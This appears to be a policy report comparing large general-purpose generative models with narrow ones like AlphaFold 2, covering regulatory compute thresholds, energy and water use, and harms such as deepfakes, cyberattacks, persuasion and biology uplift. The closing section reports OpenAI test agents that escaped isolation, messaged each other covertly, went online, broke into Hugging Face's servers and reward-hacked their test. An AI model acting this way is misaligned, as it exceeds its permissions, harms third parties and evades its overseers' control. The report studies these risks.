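ESM3 and Evo 2 are generative in a stronger sense, because they produce new biological sequences. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The company used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula 6*ND* gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training either model took more compute than GPT-3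 but far less than the largest language models of the time. Llama 3.1 405B used about 36 times as much as ESM3, and Grok-3, released in the same month as Evo 2, used about 200 times as much as Evo 2.

Both models are above the EU's line of 10²³ FLOP, so their status under the Commission's test depends on whether a string of letters for amino acids or DNA counts as language. Researchers sometimes treat it as language. Rahman and colleagues, for example, include models that predict protein sequences among their language models. The Commission's reason for choosing language suggests that it doesn't count, since nobody uses a protein sequence to hold a conversation or explain an argument. Even if a court ruled that it did, the exception for models that can't perform a wide range of tasks would probably exclude both models.

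That exception is weaker for Evo 2, which can design DNA, predict whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and work with genomes from bacteria to humans. A biologist could reasonably call these distinct tasks, though all belong to one field. The four tests avoid this argument because they are based on fields rather than tasks. Some models do cover more than one field. Rahman and colleagues count Galactica under both language and biology because its developers trained it for general language tasks as well as biological ones. A larger model of that kind could pass all four tests.

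ESM3 and Evo 2 were trained with about 10 and 20 times the American order's compute threshold for biological sequences, so their developers would have been prime candidates for reporting. That order has since ended. Both models fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds in California, New York and South Korea, and the EU's test probably excludes them because they are narrow.

A small language model distilled from a large one has the opposite profile, because it is general but cheap. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of answers, then trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on them. Training the student takes

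6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²² FLOP,

which is under the EU's line for general-purpose models. Writing the answers takes the teacher much longer:

2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

For the 10²³ threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that directly changes the student's parameters, so the student stays below it. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the developer must also count the compute used to generate the answers if they are private, but the total is still less than a tenth of the threshold. The compute Meta used to train the teacher doesn't count towards either threshold. The student could still be a general-purpose model in the EU if it were unusually capable for its size, but the Commission would have no reason to suspect this from its compute.

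New York's legislature tried to deal with this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes. That version also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A definition of hyperscaled generative AI shouldn't copy this approach. A distilled model may inherit some of its teacher's abilities and faults, but it runs on far less hardware and many more people can build one, so it belongs with other small general-purpose models.

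The last case is an agent that combines the report's two standard examples, a language model and AlphaFold. An agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate. A user might ask one whether a mutation is likely to damage a protein. The language model finds the sequence, sends it to AlphaFold, reads the predicted structure and confidence score, and writes an explanation. AlphaFold does the same thing it would do for a biologist, but the product can also write emails, give legal advice and produce code. The language model can also make mistakes, such as sending the wrong sequence or ignoring a low confidence score.

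If this product used Llama 3.1 405B as its language model, AlphaFold 2 would add only about 0.008% to the total training compute, so the product's classification depends on the language model. If the developer replaced that model with one small enough to run on a phone, the agent would still be general but no longer hyperscaled.

The laws are less well suited to agents because they mostly regulate models. Sexton warns that agentic systems will escape model-level rules, although they pose different risks from the models inside them. In the EU, the duties attached to a language model still apply when a company builds it into a product. But thresholds based on training compute can't distinguish an agent that only answers questions from one that can also run AlphaFold and order laboratory supplies if both contain the same model.

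### Which tests do the sorting

Size and breadth determine almost entirely which models belong to the class. A test of size alone would include AlphaGo Zero, and with a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP it would also include ESM3 and Evo 2. Without a size test, the class would include every distilled chatbot that runs on a laptop. The EU and California both combine the two criteria, but their size thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand.

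The generative test changes none of the six results. It could matter for a very large model that only recognises or classifies things across many fields, but such models are rare. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues found only one non-generative vision model near the frontier of compute, Google's ViT-22B. Legislators have not made the number of builders a condition either. The closest substitute is California's revenue test, which measures how much a company earns rather than how many others could build such a model.

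When a product contains several models, the tests should apply to the broadest model that a user's request can reach. A website that sends amino acid sequences straight to AlphaFold is domain-restricted. If the same website puts a frontier chatbot in front of AlphaFold, it has the chatbot's breadth. Even if the page invites only questions about proteins, a user may be able to get the chatbot to answer questions on other subjects.

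## Electricity, water and emissions

A model's environmental impact depends on how much electricity it uses, how that electricity is generated, how much water cools the computers and what resources went into making them. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 22 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, nearly 3,000 times a rough estimate for AlphaFold 2. But for a popular model, answering prompts can soon use more than training did.

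### How the accounting works

A chip that draws 700 watts uses 700 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh), every hour. For a whole training run,

energy = chips × power per chip × hours × facility overhead

A data centre's electricity overhead is mostly cooling and losses in power conversion. Engineers express it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity the data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres, so 100 kWh of computing needs another 9 kWh of overhead.

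The next step converts energy into emissions:

emissions = energy × carbon intensity + a share of the emissions from making the hardware

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas released per kWh of electricity, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming (CO₂e). The location-based method of calculating it uses the average for the local grid, while the market-based method gives a company credit for the clean electricity it has paid for. For the same electricity in 2024, Google's figure was 345 grams per kWh by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method.

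A job's share of the emissions from manufacturing its hardware depends on how much of the hardware's life it uses. If a server lasts five years, a one-month run accounts for a sixtieth of those emissions.

Water has two main parts:

water = computing energy × litres evaporated per kWh + water used to generate the electricity

Google's data centres evaporate about 1.15 litres of water per kWh for cooling. Power stations often use water too, and can account for more of the total than cooling does. *Information is Physical*, a working paper by Şimşek on AI's environmental costs, cites an estimate that training GPT-3 evaporated 700,000 litres on site. The estimated total, including water used to generate electricity and make servers, was 5.4 million litres, nearly eight times as much.

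### Training AlphaFold 2 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model at up to 700 watts:

(3.084 × 10⁷) × 0.7 ≈ 2.16 × 10⁷ kWh, or 21.6 GWh.

The card describes the 700-watt figure as adjusted for overhead, but 700 watts is the chip's own maximum, so the figure probably excludes overhead.

AlphaFold 2 used 64 chips for 11 days, or 16,896 chip-hours. Jumper and colleagues don't say how much power the chips drew. At an assumed 450 watts each,

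16,896 × 0.45 ≈ 7,600 kWh, or 7.6 megawatt-hours (MWh).

Meta estimates the 405B model's location-based emissions at 8,930 tonnes of CO₂e, which works out to about 414 grams per kWh. The table uses that rate for AlphaFold 2 as well, and Google's cooling rate for both models. The water figures are illustrative because neither developer published its own.

| | AlphaFold 2 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
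|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 16,896 | 30.84 million | 1,800 |
| Power per chip | 450 W, assumed | Up to 700 W | 1.6 |
| Electricity before overhead | 7.6 MWh | 21.6 GWh | 2,800 |
| Location-based emissions | 3.1 tonnes | 8,930 tonnes | 2,800 |
| Cooling water | 8,700 litres | 25 million litres | 2,800 |

On these figures, training AlphaFold 2 used about as much electricity as the average American accounts for in seven months, including commercial and industrial use. Training Llama 3.1 405B used as much as 1,700 Americans account for in a year.

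The ratio is less certain than the table suggests. When Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2, training took about 50,000 GPU hours, or 20 MWh at an assumed 400 watts, which would make the ratio about 1,100. Six full training runs of the original would use about 46 MWh, but a fair comparison would also have to include Meta's experimental runs, which the card doesn't list separately. Other processors and memory in the servers add to both totals. The ratio for a single run is probably on the order of 1,000.

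The gap in training electricity is wider for the largest models. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, cites a reported 310 gigawatt-hours for training Grok 4. That is about 40,000 times the estimate for AlphaFold 2.

Models of similar size can cause very different emissions because some grids supply much lower-carbon electricity than others. Training BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, used 433 MWh and caused 24.7 tonnes of operational emissions, according to Şimşek. GPT-3, with almost the same number of parameters, caused 502 tonnes. Şimşek attributes the difference mainly to BLOOM's lower-carbon electricity. Counting more sources, including hardware manufacturing, raises BLOOM's total above 50 tonnes, so operational figures can leave out half the emissions when the electricity is clean.

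Newer models don't always cause more emissions. ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card* reproduces Meta's estimate of 1,999 tonnes for training Llama 4, less than a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

Meta reports market-based emissions of zero for both generations because it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. The chips may still have used electricity from other sources, since a company can match a computer that runs at midnight with solar power generated at noon. Falk and Gaffney (2026), in *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI Hyperscalers*, want companies to match their new demand hour by hour with additional clean electricity in the same region. The location-based figure is better for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the developer's renewable energy purchases.

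### Why the energy gap is smaller than the compute gap

Llama 3.1 405B took about 13,000 times as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 but only about 2,800 times as much electricity, because its chips did more operations per joule (one watt for one second). At peak speed, the chips compare as follows:

- H100: 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ÷ 700 watts ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule
- TPU v3: 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ÷ 450 watts ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule

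The newer chip is about five times as efficient at peak speed, but neither chip reaches its peak in practice. Meta's chip-hours imply that Llama's training ran at about 34% of peak speed, while the compute estimate for AlphaFold 2 assumes 40%. These figures lower the newer chip's advantage to about 4.5 times, which accounts for the difference between the two ratios.

The energy ratio is also more reliable than the compute ratio. If AlphaFold 2's chips reached only 15% of peak speed, its training compute would be well under half the usual estimate, and the compute gap would grow. The electricity estimate would not change, because it depends on how long the chips ran and how much power they drew.

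Chips keep getting more energy-efficient, and Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's Ironwood is 30 times as efficient as the company's first publicly available TPU. A future model could therefore use many times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B for the same electricity, although developers have mostly used better chips to train larger models.

### What one prompt uses

Elsworth and colleagues at Google made the most detailed company disclosure, measuring the machines that served the Gemini assistant in May 2025. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, about as much as nine seconds of television. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, other processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02 Wh, and facility overhead 0.02 Wh. If the team had counted only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres, as a typical benchmark would, the figure would have been 0.10 Wh.

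Google made these measurements itself and benefits from a low number, but its method is public. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain what that included. Epoch AI independently estimated about 0.3 Wh.

The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment in July 2025 with the French environment agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. Elsworth and colleagues summarise its results for a 400-token reply. A life-cycle assessment tries to cover a product's effects from raw materials to disposal, so its boundary is much wider than Google's.

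| Measured use | Electricity | Emissions (CO₂e) | Water | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL | Serving only; market-based emissions, with a share for hardware; cooling water only |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | – | 0.3 mL | Undisclosed |
| 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant, 2025 | – | 1.14 g | 45 mL | Life-cycle assessment |
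| Medium text query, benchmark in 2026 report | 0.05 Wh | – | – | GPUs only |
| Agentic query, benchmark in 2026 report | About 50 Wh | – | – | GPUs only |

Mistral's emissions figure is 38 times Google's, and its water figure is 173 times as high. Much of the emissions gap is due to accounting. At the location-based intensity of 345 grams per kWh, the Gemini prompt's electricity would cause 0.083 grams of emissions instead of 0.023. Adding 0.010 grams for hardware and other direct sources gives 0.093 grams, about a twelfth of Mistral's figure. The remaining gap could come from Mistral's wider boundary, a less efficient model, longer replies or all three, so these figures aren't enough to tell whether Gemini is cleaner than Mistral's assistant.

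The last two rows come from AI Energy Score, a benchmark that the International Energy Agency (IEA) used in its 2026 report on energy and AI. Ritchie, who summarises the report, notes that including the energy used by the rest of the facility could double these figures.

Older estimates are much higher, and critics still use them. Şimşek quotes a 2024 IEA figure of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request, which is more than eight times Altman's figure. It is out of date if efficiency has improved as much as companies claim. Google reports that its median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mainly because of changes to its models.

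Google's median can mislead in the opposite direction, because multiplying it by the number of prompts can understate total energy use. To find the median, the team ranked its models by average energy per prompt and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. It chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average, which is reasonable for describing a typical prompt. But if 99 prompts used 0.24 Wh each and one used 50 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh and the average 0.74 Wh, so a total based on the median would be less than a third of the true one.

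### When use outweighs training

ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion queries a day, going by Ritchie's comparison. At Altman's average of 0.34 Wh, they use

(2.5 × 10⁹) × 0.34 Wh ≈ 0.85 GWh a day.

At that rate, ChatGPT's queries use as much electricity in about 25 days as training Llama 3.1 405B did. In a year they use about 0.31 TWh, the reported figure for training Grok 4. These comparisons use other companies' models because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much electricity its training runs used. They still show how quickly queries can use as much electricity as a single training run, even when each query uses very little.

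Agentic tasks use much more electricity than ordinary queries. Those in the benchmark involve four to six consecutive model calls, and Ritchie estimates that each task uses 100 Wh, including the electricity used by the rest of the facility. If just 1% of those 2.5 billion daily queries were agent runs of this kind, they would use 2.5 GWh a day, or three-quarters of the total, while the other 99% would use 0.84 GWh. Long reasoning also increases electricity use, though usually by less.

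A single use of AlphaFold 2 takes no less energy than a single use of a chatbot. Predicting the structure of a 256-amino-acid protein takes 0.6 minutes on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed 300 watts, that is 3 Wh, or about 12 median Gemini prompts, excluding the database search. The V100 is less efficient than the chips that run Gemini, so a newer chip would narrow the difference.

AlphaFold 2 has probably also used more electricity for inference than for training. The program has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of drug-discovery methods. If each prediction took 1.1 minutes on a V100, the time Jumper and colleagues give for a protein of 384 amino acids, the predictions would have used about 1.1 GWh in total. That is over 100 times the estimate for training the model, but about as much as ChatGPT's queries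 use in 31 hours. Biologists can reuse the stored structures, whereas a chatbot normally has to generate a new answer for each user.

### How much of the world total is generative AI?

The IEA estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before and about 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Its higher and lower scenarios for 2030 differ from this by only about 100 TWh, because data centres and power supplies take years to build. The scenarios diverge much more by 2035.

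AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh of electricity in 2025, just under a third of the total for all data centres. Their consumption grew by 50% that year, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. "AI-focused" describes the building and its hardware, so these figures don't measure how much of the work is generative or how much involves the largest models.

Chatbot text accounts for little of the electricity that AI-focused data centres use. Ritchie repeats a calculation from the IEA's report that assumes 10 billion text queries a day worldwide, at a generous 1 Wh each. The total is 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of these data centres' use. Training the largest models also adds little, since ten runs the size of Grok 4's would use only another 2%. The rest must include experiments, smaller training runs, video generation, agents, recommendation systems, advertising, content moderation, translation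 and AI summaries in search results, but companies don't publish a breakdown.

Hyperscaled generative AI therefore accounts for only part of the 155 TWh, and a smaller share of the 485 TWh. Its share is higher than the 2% for chatbot text, which leaves out training and the most demanding uses. The published data don't allow a much narrower estimate. The overall total is more reliable, because the IEA calculates it from server shipments and their power draw rather than from guesses about queries.

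AFP's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports the IEA's estimate that data centres' electricity use causes 180 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions a year, about 0.4% of the global total. The IEA's 2026 report projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

### Small prompts and a growing total

People who think the concern is exaggerated usually start with the individual user. Ritchie calculates that 100 ordinary questions use about 30 Wh, which is what the average American accounts for in just over a minute. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, says that data centres now use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Giving up chatbots does very little to reduce a person's emissions. This is less true for heavy users of agents, such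 as Ritchie's example of a person who runs 24 agentic tasks a day and uses 2.4 kWh, about 7% of the average American's daily electricity.

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) argue that demand for compute is growing faster than efficiency, and that smaller models are good enough for many tasks. For example, they found that a 0.7-gigabyte model can detect objects in images well. Şimşek cites research showing that the energy used to train models rose exponentially from 2013 to 2023, despite better chips and methods.

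Both sides can be right, because

total energy = energy per task × number of tasks.

The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, while electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Total use can rise despite such efficiency gains if the number of tasks grows faster. For example, if each prompt takes a tenth of the energy it did last year but people send 15 times as many, the total rises by 50%. The IEA also reports that the main providers' active users only tripled. More tasks per user could explain part of the difference, as could a shift to video, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

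Critics often call this a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes AI cheaper, so people use more of it. That is plausible, but a rising total doesn't prove it, because demand might have grown almost as fast without the savings, and the total would then be even higher. The explanation is most convincing for agents, which few people could afford to run if each step still cost what it did in 2023.

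Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but their share is much larger in some places, where the local grid may need new power lines. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and used a quarter of Virginia's in 2023. They were responsible for half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025 (Paraskova, 2026, *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025*). Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them less than 65 kilometres from a city of at least 100,000 people.

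Large training runs also put an unusual strain on a grid because their power demand can change suddenly. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Meta's account of training Llama 3, in which tens of thousands of chips sometimes paused or restarted together, which could instantly change the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. AlphaFold 2's 64 chips would have drawn about 29 kilowatts in total at the power assumed above, so they could not have caused a swing nearly that large.

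The effect of data centres on other people's electricity bills depends on local supply. The IEA explains that new demand can lower prices where power stations have spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs. Where supply is tight, the grid needs new investment, and prices can rise if regulators allow the cost to be passed on to all customers. Some American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas power plants on site. Such plants could supply 15–27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. They reduce demand on the grid but add emissions.

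Evaporating a million litres of water matters much more in a dry region than in a wet one, and Şimşek objects that companies are concentrating new data centres in places already short of water. Elsworth and colleagues reply that Google will use air cooling in normal operation at new sites with high water stress. But air cooling usually needs more electricity, so saving water on site can increase emissions and the water used by power stations.

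Defenders of AI argue that it will save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that known applications could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if industries adopt them widely. Falk and Gaffney caution that such estimates are scenarios for whole systems and don't show what any one company's computing has saved. Many of the applications are also narrow, such as forecasting wind power, adjusting a building's heating or scheduling irrigation. Şimşek notes that much of the research on AI's climate benefits was done before generative models became common, so it provides little evidence of what chatbots save.

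## Misuse, accidents and harm to people

Harm to people depends on what users ask for, what the model does and who is affected, not on how much power it uses. A chatbot uses about as much electricity to write a fraudulent email as to write a birthday poem. Generative models have already played a part in fraud, false court filings and a break-in at a company, none of which AlphaFold 2 could have caused. The worst feared outcomes, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, are still forecasts.

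### How breadth turns into damage

The damage a model can do depends on what range of tasks it can perform, how many people use it, what actions it can take through tools, and which of its faults affect all its users.

A wide range of tasks is hard to test. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point out that a model's ability can stay unknown until someone types the right request. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that they could steer it onto any topic. Some abilities also appear suddenly as models grow. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 80% for the full model. A harmful ability could surprise a developer in the same way. Developers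 test for dangerous abilities more thoroughly now than they did in 2022, but they can only test for the ones they think of.

A model with more users has more people who want to misuse it. If one person in 100,000 wanted to commit fraud, a service with 1.2 billion users would have 12,000 such people, and one with 3.3 million would have 33. If the smaller service were AlphaFold, they also couldn't use it for fraud.

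Giving a model tools removes a safety check. When a model only writes text, a person has to read the text and act on it. A model with tools can send an email or run a program itself, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has seen it.

AlphaFold 2 shares the last factor, since everyone who downloads the same wrong structure from its database gets the same error.

### Expected harm and the number of people exposed

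The expected harm from a system in a year is

*H* = Σ *p*ₖ × *s*ₖ × *n*ₖ

Each *k* is a kind of harm, such as fraud or bad medical advice. *n*ₖ is the number of people exposed to it, *p*ₖ is the probability that an exposed person suffers it, and *s*ₖ is how severe it is. Environmental damage and the concentration of control would be further terms.

A wider range of tasks adds terms to the sum, more users usually raise *n*, and tools can raise both *p* and *s*. Shared faults can make failures happen together without changing their average number, so the total can stay the same. The formula therefore understates the problem if 100 simultaneous failures are worse than 100 separate ones. For example, if every hospital has the same fault, patients can't go elsewhere.

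The number of users is the only part of this sum with good figures for both systems. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and AlphaFold has more than 3.3 million reported users:

(1.2 × 10⁹) / (3.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 364

ChatGPT therefore has between 100 and 1,000 times as many users as AlphaFold. ChatGPT's figure covers a single week, whereas AlphaFold's seems to include people who use it much less often, so the ratio of weekly users is probably larger.

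The ratio of two systems' user numbers does not measure their relative harm. A spelling checker may have hundreds of times as many users as a program that calculates radiation doses, but it is less dangerous. People can also be at risk from a system they don't use. A fraudster can imitate the voice of someone who has never opened a chatbot, and a patient could take a drug that chemists designed with AlphaFold's help without having heard of AlphaFold.

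### What reported incidents involve

Records of past incidents give some idea of which terms in the sum are not zero. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) collected 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. Two researchers classified each incident by who was harmed, what the harm was and what caused it.

Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, or 40%. Many of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. For example, criminals imitated company executives to obtain money, and people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge. Problems with how developers collected or used data contributed to 86 incidents, and undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI contributed to 80. Hallucination, in which a model presents false claims as fact, contributed to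 56.

Most of the incidents hurt people who had not used the system. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of every kind instead found mostly unintended harm to the systems' own users. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and traditional AI. They may be right, but the earlier team also used a different method, classifying its incidents with language models.

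These counts don't measure how common each harm is, because journalists are more likely to report a striking deepfake than a slow loss of skill among students. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was a mistake.

The incidents also involve generative AI of all sizes. In the fake pornography cases where Li and colleagues knew which tool the perpetrator had used, the tool was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator with only about a billion parameters. At least some of the harm from deepfakes therefore came from models that aren't hyperscaled. AlphaFold 2 caused none of it, because it can't produce images, voices or sentences.

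### Cyberattacks

The strongest evidence that large models could help attackers comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of AISI's separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

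A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before.

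These simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them, and the models started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but doesn't claim that it could break into well-defended ones. The tests also don't measure how many more successful attacks criminals will carry out.

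A developer can make a closed model refuse to help with attacks, but this protection may not last long. AISI found that an open-weight model was only 4 to 7 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, so a delay of a few months is useful if they make repairs in that time.

AlphaFold 2 has no counterpart to any of this, because it can't write a program or send a command to another computer.

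### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed the position with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject.

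| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters lost to the AI systems even though they had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems apparently won because they provided far more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

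In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

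The experiments demonstrated an ability to persuade, but raising a charity's donations by a few pence harmed no one. An election campaign could use the same ability to mislead voters, but it would first have to get them to talk to a chatbot. The participants had signed up for a paid study, and their political conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The experiments also don't show that persuasion requires a very large model, because they didn't include small ones. If the advantage comes from writing quickly and at length, a small model might have much of it too.

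AlphaFold 2 can't hold a conversation, so it has no equivalent of this risk.

### Help with biological weapons

Chatbots can provide a great deal of information about biology, but a person needs more than information to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the practical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without some of the usual safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus.

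Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Neither this difference nor the differences on the individual tasks were statistically significant.

Because only nine people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further before they failed.

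Bad advice explains part of the result. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 had used a workable combination and method in the laboratory. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the 56. Practical skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle in this task than it had seemed.

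Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This suggests that a new trial would find a larger benefit, but a trial is needed to confirm it.

Language models help novices much more with work on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with language models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, adds that the study covered eight sets of tasks and that the comparison group had only the internet. But novices don't make full use of what a model can do. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with language models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55–61% on their own.

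AlphaFold 2 can't explain a procedure or work out why an experiment failed, so it offers a beginner almost nothing. An expert trying to design a harmful protein could use it to predict the protein's shape, though that is a small part of making a weapon. Other narrow biology models may pose a greater risk. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that relatively small models can design toxins or new viruses that infect bacteria. Restricting a model to biology does not make it safe, because the danger here is biological.

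### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts openly published models, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mainly responsible for the incident ran on an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

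Instead, the agents found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. From 11 July they gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 19 July, and the company linked the attack to its agents the next day.

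Greenblatt (2026), summarizing an independent investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had the answers they needed, because they had found a way to cheat. But some had read online that the scoring program also checked how an answer was found, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the program didn't include it.

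OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident:

- **Reward hacking.** The agents pursued a high score by means the developers had not intended.
- **Persistence.** They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.
- **Unauthorised communication.** Agents with separate tasks shared discoveries and divided up the work.
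- **Adopted goals.** Agents took on aims that other agents had posted, and some stopped working on their own tasks.

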